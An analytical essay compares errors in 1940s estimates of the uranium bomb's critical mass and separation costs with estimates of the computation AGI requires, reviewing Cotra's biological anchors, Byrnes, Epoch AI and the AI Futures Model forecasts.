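Frisch and Peierls looked further because they feared a German bomb, and the British government checked their answer because it was alarming. A government that believes a bomb is out of reach has no such reason to pay for measurements. The British estimate was badly wrong, but physicists soon began to correct it. The German assumption that the amount of uranium needed hardly mattered went untested until the Americans dropped a bomb.

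## Did the smaller mass make the bomb as much easier as it seemed?

The cost of a uranium bomb depended on two factors, the critical mass and the cost of separating each kilogram of uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls had a new estimate only for the critical mass. Separating each kilogram turned out to cost about forty times what British scientists and engineers had forecast in 1941. A bomb was still far easier to make than if it had needed tons of uranium-235, but much harder than it seemed from the 600-gram estimate.

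### What separation cost

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) estimated that a plant to separate one kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost about £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The plant would use gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through very fine mesh. Nobody had tried this on uranium outside the laboratory, but the committee thought it did "not appear unduly difficult" as chemical engineering.

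The American separation plants cost at least $870 million, which Ord points out is more than 40 times the British figure. He describes the British plant as making ten bombs a year, but the MAUD Committee's own figure was three a month, so it is safer to compare the amounts of material. By the end of the war the American plants produced enough for one bomb every two months, and each bomb held 64 kilograms of uranium, 80% of it uranium-235. That is a little under a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, so the Americans spent more than 40 times as much for nearly the capacity that the committee had planned.

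The forecast of running costs was also far too low. Ord compares an expected $1.4 million per bomb with an actual $97 million, about 70 times as much. His lower figure seems to assume ten bombs a year as well. According to the encyclopedia article *Tube Alloys*, the British expected to spend £1.5 million a year on running the plant and £2 million on uranium and other materials, a total of $14 million. At three bombs a month, that is only about $400,000 per bomb, and the actual cost was about 250 times as much. This is partly because each American bomb used five or six times as much uranium as the British had planned. Per kilogram of uranium, running costs were about 40 times the forecast, much like construction costs.

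American forecasts were higher than the British one but still much too low. In November 1941 Arthur Compton's committee for the National Academy of Sciences (1941) expected a separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million, but described its figures as "only the roughest estimates". Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) estimated that a diffusion plant making a kilogram a day would cost $150 million, and the whole programme about $400 million, less than a quarter of what the Americans eventually spent.

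| Date | Source | Separation plant | Uranium-235 in a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | $20 million | about 11 kg |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | $50–100 million | 2 to 100 kg |
| December 1942 | Bush | $150 million | about 25 kg |
| 1945, as built | Ord | at least $870 million | about 51 kg |

The Americans built plants for several separation methods at once because they did not know which would work in time, and this explains some of the overrun. But building the diffusion plant alone cost about $440 million, more than 20 times the British forecast for a plant of the same type. This estimate uses Ord's figures, by which the plant took 27% of the Manhattan Project's budget and 89% of that went on construction.

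The timetables were much more accurate than the cost estimates. The MAUD Committee expected material for the first bomb by the end of 1943, which was over a year too early, but Compton's committee allowed three or four years and was right. Ord attributes the accuracy of the later American timetable partly to a very large budget, which let managers put more money into any route to a bomb that fell behind.

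The cost of separation also depended on the method. Compton's committee had considered centrifuges one of the two most promising methods, but by December 1942 the Americans had reduced the work to limited research. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work, and Ord estimates that they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. He thinks wartime engineers could have done the same. The MAUD Committee's forecast was therefore far too low for the methods available in 1945, but not necessarily for the best method engineers could have developed.

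### Did the exact mass matter?

Compton's committee had treated the exact size of the bomb as a minor question, because a larger bomb would do more damage. This makes sense if the aim is a fixed amount of destruction. The committee calculated that devastating Germany's military and industrial targets would take 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235, and on that reasoning the number of bombs made from it hardly matters.

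A year later Bush disagreed. The estimated critical amount had risen since June from 5–10 kilograms to about 15, and an efficient bomb would need about 25. He wanted one very powerful bomb and the ability to follow it with others. A bomb of 5 to 10 kilograms would have been destructive enough for this purpose, but physicists no longer believed it would explode. The additional uranium-235 therefore brought little military advantage, but it required larger and more expensive plants. Bush gave this as one reason the programme's estimated cost had risen. The other was that the Americans had hoped to reduce four production methods to one or two, but had dropped only one.

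Bush's reasoning better describes what happened. The Americans planned for a fixed rate of production, about one bomb a month, so the size of the plant they needed depended directly on the mass of each bomb.

### The tons moved to the feedstock

Even a bomb light enough for an aircraft takes tons of uranium to make. Suppose it needs 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, so the plant must start with at least

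50 kg / 0.007 ≈ 7,100 kg,

or about seven tons of natural uranium. This is a minimum, because no plant recovers all the uranium-235. Ord gives the actual requirement as about 10 tons per American bomb.

Perrin's sphere of 40 tons of uranium oxide would have contained about 34 tons of uranium, so the natural uranium needed for a bomb was within a factor of four of the amount in his calculation. The two amounts are physically unrelated, because Perrin's was the uranium in the critical sphere itself, while the other was the uranium fed into an enrichment plant, and nearly all of that never went into the bomb.

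Einstein's letter had warned that a uranium bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry, and that worry disappeared once the estimated mass of uranium-235 fell to kilograms. The smaller mass helped much less with production. According to Ord, most of the major powers could obtain enough natural uranium, although the Soviet Union and Japan had trouble. The great expense was in processing it, which was the obstacle Bohr had identified in 1939.

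### Was Bohr right?

Bohr came to Los Alamos in December 1943 after escaping from occupied Denmark, as Nuclear Secrecy recounts. When he saw the scale of the American project, he joked that he had been right. According to the National Park Service's *Other Places*, "essentially, Bohr was right", and the article in Inference reaches the same conclusion.

Teller did remember Bohr making the remark about a factory. In *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, an interview recorded in June 1996, he recalled Bohr telling a group of physicists that they could not get the material for a bomb "unless you wanted to turn the whole country into a factory". This supports the popular version, including its claim that a bomb could not be built, better than Wheeler's accounts do. But Teller was speaking 57 years later, when the story was already famous, and the transcript places the meeting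 at Stanford rather than Princeton.

Ord thinks the outcome counts against Bohr's remark that building the bomb would require turning the United States into one huge factory. At its peak, the project used 0.4% of American output and 0.2% of the workforce. Taken literally, Bohr's remark overstated the output needed by a factor of about 250.

Bohr was still right about the obstacle, and close to right about most countries. The 0.4% is a share of America's very large economy. A country with a twentieth of America's output would have had to spend 8% of its own output, during a war, to do the same work at the same cost.

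His remark would have been nearly right even for the United States if a bomb had needed tons of uranium-235. Wendell Furry's yard-wide sphere would have weighed about seven and a half tons, nearly 150 times the uranium-235 in the American bomb. At the rate they reached in 1945, the American plants would have needed more than twenty years to produce it. Separation accounted for about 60% of the project's cost, or roughly a quarter of one percent of American output at the peak. If the cost had grown in proportion to the material, producing one such sphere every two months would have taken about a third of the country's output.

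Bohr's conclusion was therefore wrong because the mass was smaller. The smaller mass made the bomb more than a hundred times easier than Furry's sphere would have been, but not as easy as Frisch and Peierls hoped. A plant producing a kilogram a day would have supplied one of their proposed bombs every day, but the Americans got one bomb every two months.

### What the revision changed

In response to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, Henry Tizard, who headed the government's committee on air warfare, asked the physicist George Thomson to look into the idea of a uranium bomb. Thomson's group, later called the MAUD Committee, first met on 10 April 1940, according to the bookseller Ptak (2008). Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, but Reed notes that Thomson arranged for them to act as consultants.

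This modest response suited the evidence. The memorandum had persuaded the committee's members only that someone should find out whether a bomb would work, and the committee later wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief".

The committee's report had a larger effect in the United States. Vannevar Bush had just received a disappointing report from the National Academy of Sciences when he and his deputy, James Conant, saw a draft of the British report in July 1941. As Atomic Archive explains, the draft contained specific plans for a bomb from scientists whom Bush, Conant and the President trusted. Bush brought in Enrico Fermi to lead the theoretical work and Harold Urey to lead isotope separation. He also asked Compton to examine the critical mass and the bomb's destructive power, partly to check the British results. In Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Conant on the Role of the British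 in the Manhattan Project* (2012), Alex Wellerstein calls the British "instrumental" in prodding the Americans into serious action.

The small mass was only part of what persuaded the Americans. The British report also described a production method and estimated the bomb's cost and completion date, both too optimistically. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 then brought the United States into the war, so nobody can know how far the American programme would have gone because of the report alone.

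Optimism about the mass continued to help the project. On 9 March 1942, a few weeks after Breit and Oppenheimer had estimated 5 kilograms, Bush told Roosevelt that "the amount necessary appears to be less". Roosevelt answered two days later that "the whole thing should be pushed", in letters that Reed quotes. The true critical mass was about nine times the 5-kilogram estimate. By December the estimate had tripled and the expected cost had grown, but Bush still recommended going ahead with the highest priority.

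### How a bad estimate supported a good decision

Frisch and Peierls were wrong about the critical mass by a factor of about 77, but the British government was still right to investigate. This is a technical judgement that a uranium bomb was feasible and worth checking, and it doesn't address whether anyone should have built or used one.

The error did little harm because the true value would probably have led to the same decision. The MAUD Committee wrote that its estimate of the critical size was unlikely to be "so far in error as to invalidate the general conclusions". Its planned plant would have taken about six weeks to produce 46 kilograms, or one critical mass, which comes to about eight a year. A government that wanted three bombs a month would probably still have wanted eight a year.

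The committee had no such margin on cost. The plant it estimated at £5 million would have cost about £218 million at American prices. Ptak thinks Britain could not have afforded the project while fighting the war, and at that price he is probably right. Given the correct figures, research would still have been justified in both countries, but building the plant would have been justified only in the United States.

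It also helped that the first steps were cheap. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years, less than 1% of the eventual total. The MAUD Committee wanted to test a model of the plant before any large spending, and Compton's committee asked for "some millions of dollars" for trial units and measurements. If the critical mass had turned out to be tons, either government could have stopped at little cost.

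The Americans later gave up this caution. Bush reported in December 1942 that they would start on a diffusion plant of 4,600 units without waiting to finish a ten-stage pilot plant. By then the evidence about the physics was much better, and the physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better, but the cost was still a guess. The Americans could take that risk because they were at war, feared a German bomb and had a budget that could absorb the overrun. A peacetime government that had approved $20 million might well have cancelled the project long before the bill reached $870 million.

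Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, thought the margin was smaller than this suggests. Reed quotes him as saying that all the committees and plans would have "come to naught" if a few cross sections had differed by a factor of two. He meant the real values, not estimates of them. If all the cross sections for uranium-235 had been half as large, the critical mass would have been about 370 kilograms, and the American plants would have needed more than a year to produce it and would not have finished before the war ended.

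Frisch and Peierls could not have known in 1940 that American industry could produce the true critical mass, and their estimate did not show that it could. The case for acting on the estimate rested on how little it would cost to find out.

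## How do researchers estimate the computation that AGI needs?

Frisch and Peierls had a sound formula for the critical mass but poor numbers to put into it. Researchers who estimate how much computation AGI needs have no such formula, because no theory gives the computation required for a given level of intelligence. For decades they reasoned from the only working example, the human brain. More recently, some have extrapolated from what AI systems can already do.

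Researchers estimate two quantities. The first is the number of arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) needed to run a system. The second is training compute, the total number of operations (FLOP) used in training, the process by which the system learns. Training may take a data centre months even if the finished system runs on one computer. The early comparisons with the brain covered only the computation needed to run a system.

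### Counting the brain's operations

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, because engineers had written vision programs that did roughly the same job. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a retina, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and got about 10¹³ operations per second. In 1997 he raised this to 10¹⁴. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

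Supercomputers passed all these figures by about 2013, but none of those machines was an AGI. Reaching the brain's speed was therefore not enough, though this doesn't refute the estimates, because nobody knew what program to run on the machines.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more careful estimate in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Carlsmith assumed that reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His central figure was about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which he thought was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software.

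The numbers of synapses and signals come from rough measurements. The range of 1 to 100 operations is a judgement about how much of a neuron's behaviour matters for thinking, which nobody knows how to measure directly.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued for a lower figure. He estimated the computation needed to run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, a few years after people learn how to build one. He preferred the lower count of synapses and thought one operation per signal was enough, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

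Byrnes also thought that copying the brain neuron by neuron would be wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes far longer. For this reason he would lower the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admitted that he had not justified the number. He therefore called 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card in 2023, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one such card could run a human-level AGI at human speed. The median estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times his bound, although its test of AGI was easier to pass than his.

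The main objection to Byrnes's bound is that a graphics card is limited by how fast it can fetch numbers from memory, as well as by how fast it can do arithmetic. The RTX 4090 can fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second. If a brain-like system performs 10¹⁴ operations per second and has to fetch one byte for each, it needs about 100 such cards.

The brain's sparse wiring makes it even harder to simulate efficiently on graphics cards. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the neurons around it, and few neurons are active at any moment. Graphics cards reach full speed only when they multiply dense tables of numbers, so most of their computation would go to connections that don't exist. Including those missing connections might mean updating 10¹⁵ connections 100 times a second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

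Byrnes replies that an AGI would not need to store every synapse. He first estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which the card could read 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised this limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory can hold, but Byrnes kept his original probabilities.

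The objection is convincing as an estimate of the computation needed to imitate the brain's circuits on existing chips, but Byrnes was estimating how much a program designed for those chips would need to do the same work. His figure could well be right, but it depends on an algorithm that nobody had when he wrote.

### From running to training

An estimate of the FLOP/s needed to run an AGI is little help in estimating its training compute. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, put the same ratio at several hundred million. That is roughly ten million times the human ratio, and Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

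*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra, is the best-known attempt to estimate training compute directly. Instead of AGI, her milestone was transformative AI, by which she meant a single trained model whose copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation training such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020, and then when a project could afford it.

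### The six anchors

Cotra considered six ways, which she called anchors, to estimate from biology how much computation AGI needs. She adjusted each for how well human-designed systems compare with natural ones.

The lifetime anchor assumes that a model can learn about as efficiently as a person. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned from as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes.

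For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total computation done by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. She assumed a span of about 10¹⁶ seconds, with 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, as much as a nematode worm. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) mistakenly gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵. Cotra's calculation and her stated median both come to 10⁴¹. Ahuja and Schmidt also give her figure as 10⁴¹ in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023). Using a method based on thermodynamics, they proposed an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰.

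Cotra gave the most weight to three neural network anchors. These assume a model that performs about 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", ten times her estimate for the brain. A subjective second is the time in which the model handles as much information as a person does in one second. She estimated from existing networks that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger networks need more training examples, and she used measured trends to estimate how many.

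The three anchors differ in the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives an answer almost at once, but learning to run a company might take years of experience per example. Training compute is the operations per subjective second, multiplied by the horizon in subjective seconds and by the number of examples. For the medium horizon, the median is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. Cotra's result implies roughly 10¹⁴ examples, so the calculation is approximately

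10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The genome anchor uses the same method with a horizon of years, but assumes that the model needs as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. That is about 750 million, roughly 400,000 times fewer than in the neural network anchors.

| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
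| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about 1 year) | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the uncertainty within each anchor widens the range. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

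Cotra also lowered the probability of small requirements, because companies could already afford them. The largest training run she considered, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much computation could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷. This raised the median of the lifetime anchor from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

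The horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. In one of her illustrations, a fixed share of the training examples has the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. She had no measurement to determine that share. Lowering it from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from about 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the training computation by about 150,000.

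The weights are also judgements, and Cotra said that they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. A 2022 summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, the reverse of the report's own weights.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra turned the requirement into a date by forecasting how quickly it would become affordable. As Epoch AI explains, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on a single training run would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a fixed limit.

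The medium-horizon requirement was about 300 billion times the computation that AlphaStar had used. Cotra allowed algorithms to reduce it by a factor of 1,000 and cheaper chips to contribute a factor of up to a million. Raising the budget from $1 million to 1% of American output, which was over $200 billion in 2020, adds a factor of about 200,000. These factors multiply to about 2 × 10¹⁴, which is more than enough to meet the medium-horizon requirement. The evolution anchor, at 10¹⁸ times AlphaStar's computation, would be much harder to reach, even with the larger algorithmic improvement that Cotra allowed for it.

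The calculation gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), it gave a 10% chance by 2031 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In a retrospective, Alexander now considers that date about twenty years too late. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the model had also given about a 15% chance by 2036, and that these figures were close to her overall view at the time.

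### The breakthrough that the model left out

Cotra knew that the requirement might also fall abruptly. In a passage that Alexander's retrospective quotes, she distinguished steady improvement from a breakthrough that takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Frisch's question about pure uranium-235 similarly made a bomb seem feasible.

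Cotra's model essentially does not include an algorithmic breakthrough, as Karnofsky, who defends her report, agrees. Under every anchor, the compute requirement falls at a steady rate and then levels off. Cotra gave a 10% chance that the requirement in 2020 was larger than the evolution anchor predicted, and assumed that in that case nobody would develop transformative AI this century. She called this assumption "somewhat conservative". A breakthrough would matter most in that case.

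The wide range of anchors partly makes up for this, because it covers the possibility that the requirement was always much lower than the median. But that is uncertainty about what 2020 methods could do, which is different from the possibility that someone finds a better method in, say, 2030. Cotra acknowledged a related gap in her treatment of horizon lengths. She expected researchers to learn to shorten them over time, and wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely in later years.

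### Does the brain's computation tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had followed such forecasts for decades, rejected the method altogether. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) compares it with predicting AGI's arrival from the brain's power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computer programs use energy in different ways, so you can infer almost nothing about a program's consumption from the brain's. Yudkowsky thought that they also use computation in different ways, and that the amount the brain uses is therefore almost no guide to the amount AGI needs.

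He also objected to assuming that new ideas reduce the requirement at a steady rate. One of his examples, which appears in Alexander's 2022 review, is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go professional in 2016. If better algorithms halve the computation a task needs every few years, a programmer using 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much computation. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to publish ways of training deep neural networks, and they lacked the ideas needed to match AlphaGo even on a computer 16 times as fast.

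Karnofsky replies in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that certain amounts of computation would probably be enough for AGI even if researchers only scaled up existing methods. A better design would only make AGI arrive sooner. Cotra thought it about 80% likely that the amount in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods, and about 90% likely that the amount in the evolution anchor would be.

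This answers part of the objection. An upper bound can be useful without describing how anyone will build the system. Furry's yard-wide sphere of uranium-235, for example, was certainly large enough to explode. But an upper bound doesn't give a median date. Cotra's median of 2052 depends on how she weighted the anchors, and Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to distrust those weights, particularly as evidence against an early date.

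Even the evolution anchor is not a guaranteed upper bound, because it counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment. Cotra expected this to take much less computation than running the models acting in it. That seems reasonable for a model the size of a human brain, but less so for a worm whose nervous system performs 10,000 operations a second.

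### Extrapolating from present systems

By 2023 researchers had enough data on AI systems to estimate the requirement without starting from biology. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and how well a model predicts text. It estimates how much training compute a model would need before its writing became very hard to tell from a person's. The estimate still depends on a judgment about how long a passage the model must imitate before it could do a person's work.

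The Direct Approach also distinguishes physical FLOP, the operations a computer performs, from effective FLOP, which include the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient and a company uses three times as many operations, its effective compute grows ninefold.

The AI Futures Model, which a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project updated in 2026, also uses effective compute. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters extrapolate three measures of present systems to the levels they expect of an automated coder, infer from each how much effective compute it would take to get there, and combine the results.

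| Measure | What the data show | What the forecasters guess |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | How long a coding task AI can complete, in human working time | The length an automated coder needs, and whether growth speeds up |
| Coding speed-up | Small trials, and surveys of engineers who use AI | The true speed-up now, its growth rate and the level an automated coder needs |
| Revenue | The leading AI company's annual revenue, and models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks | The revenue at which an automated coder would exist |

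The original version relied on task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would take over the tasks that a model completes about half the time. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially since 2019. It is hard to know how long the time horizon must be before AI could seriously speed up its own development. According to Alexander's retrospective, the AI Futures group guessed a few weeks to a few months. The group has since said that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

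A trend over time also doesn't show how much of the growth came from computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that training compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Their model assumes that spending on computation also produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in that spending would slow algorithmic progress too. The trend alone cannot confirm this assumption about why compute and time horizons rose together.

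The forecasters now prefer the coding speed-up because they find it easier to say how large it would be for an automated coder. In a simplified version of the model, the extra speed that comes from AI (the speed-up minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI currently made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

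The starting value, the present speed-up, is uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Engineers at Anthropic, asked in April 2026, gave an average of 4, which Kokotajlo thought was probably an overestimate. With his other assumptions unchanged, the automated coder is about 44 months away if the present speed-up is 1.04 and about 13 months away if it is 4. The choice of end point matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds about four months.

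The full model replaces the simple curve with assumptions about how coding tasks vary in difficulty. The forecasters fit it to today's speed-up and the rate at which that speed-up is growing, then use it to estimate the effective compute at which AI alone could do all the coding. Their forecasts assume that developers proceed as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down.

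The forecasters predict revenue by fitting a curve to past data, in which revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point rise in the benchmark index. They concede that this method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as how much of its computation a company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him nearly the same date. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because one person chose the end points for all three measures, and all three rely on the same forecast of effective compute. Another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, entered his own inputs, and the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He thought the model was overconfident and lowered the estimate to 60%.

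To get from an automated coder to AGI, the model simulates how quickly AI would improve itself once it did the coding. The simulation relies on further guesses about how good the AI would be at choosing which experiments to run.

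## Have estimates of AGI's compute requirement already been revised?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. Six years later, the dates under serious discussion for AGI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The dates moved earlier because researchers improved AI methods much faster than Cotra expected and companies increased their computing power somewhat faster, not because someone had found a better estimate of how much computation a model would need with 2020 methods.

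### What the forecast got wrong

Alexander takes his figures from a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, but most of his criticisms apply to the original too. He compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
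| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The forecast of 2.8 follows from the other two forecasts. The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, as the forecast for effective compute and as the actual growth in computation alone.

The forecasters came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. They left out changes in the length of training runs, which accounts for some of the gap in the first row. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, where the measured rate was 2.3 times the forecast. This doesn't look like much for a single year, but it compounds. Over five years the algorithmic error alone comes to

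(3.0 / 1.3)⁵ ≈ 65.

The error in the growth of computation adds a factor of about 3.5, so effective compute ended up about 230 times as large as the forecast implied.

A factor of 65 is close to the factor of 77 by which Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass. Both calculations magnified an error in one input, because the critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross sections and algorithmic progress compounds each year. But the 600-gram figure was wrong by the full factor from the start, while the algorithmic error grew from a factor of 2.3 after one year to about 5 after two, so anyone who kept measuring could have noticed it while it was still small. The errors also had opposite effects, since Frisch and Peierls made the bomb look easier than it was and Cotra made transformative AI look further off.

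### Why the rate was too low

Cotra based her rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of progress in image recognition. They measured how much computation each of six leading networks from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less than AlexNet itself. On their trend line, the requirement halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

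Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with the requirement halving only every two to three and a half years. She suspected that the study overstated the progress to expect on a transformative model, because image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers can work on directly. Nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model in that way, and such a model might also need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language.

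Cotra's adjustment caused the smaller part of the error. If she had used 1.7 times a year unchanged, the five-year error would still have been a factor of about 18. Alexander attributes this remaining error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 network was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had considered whether her source was biased, but she expected the bias to run the other way.

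She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist cited this passage as a secondary example in a critique of the report. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that progress would be faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range. This may help explain why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Frisch and Peierls had made a similar mistake when estimating the critical size.

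### A smaller requirement or a larger supply

Effective compute combines growth in hardware with improvements in algorithms. Buying more chips gives a company more computation but doesn't change how much AGI requires, just as building another separation plant provides more enriched uranium without changing the critical mass. A better algorithm lowers the requirement itself for everyone who learns the method, much as surrounding the uranium with a layer that reflects neutrons reduces the critical mass.

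Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, which she weighted most heavily, shows how much each change contributed. Its median was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, and the largest training run she considered had used about 10²³ FLOP. The table applies the forecast rates and Epoch AI's rates to both numbers over five years.

| | 2020 | 2025, forecast rates | 2025, Epoch AI's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation required | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10³³ FLOP | 1 × 10³² FLOP |
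| Computation available | 10²³ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Required divided by available | 300 billion | 500 million | 2 million |

At Epoch AI's rates, the remaining factor of two million would take about six more years to close, until 2031. This simple calculation assumes constant rates, but a fuller one gives a similar date. Davidson's update had already brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median became 2030.

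The measured rate of algorithmic progress also conflicts with a limit in Cotra's model. For the medium-horizon anchor, she allowed better algorithms to reduce the compute requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most. Algorithms improving by a factor of 1.3 a year would have reached this limit in about 2046, but at the measured rate of 3.0 a year they reached it in 2026, and nothing suggests that progress has stopped.

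The starting figure of 3 × 10³⁴ is as uncertain as it was in 2020. Alexander argues that experience has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a day, without being AGI. But he confuses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, with Cotra's, which is how long feedback takes to arrive during training. A model might learn to do day-long tasks from feedback that arrives much sooner.

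Alexander also thinks the choice of anchor matters little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. This is true of the average, but a forecaster who believed in a different anchor would get a different date. The medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, or about one order of magnitude, so choosing one anchor over the other moves the forecast by about seven years.

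### How fast is the requirement falling?

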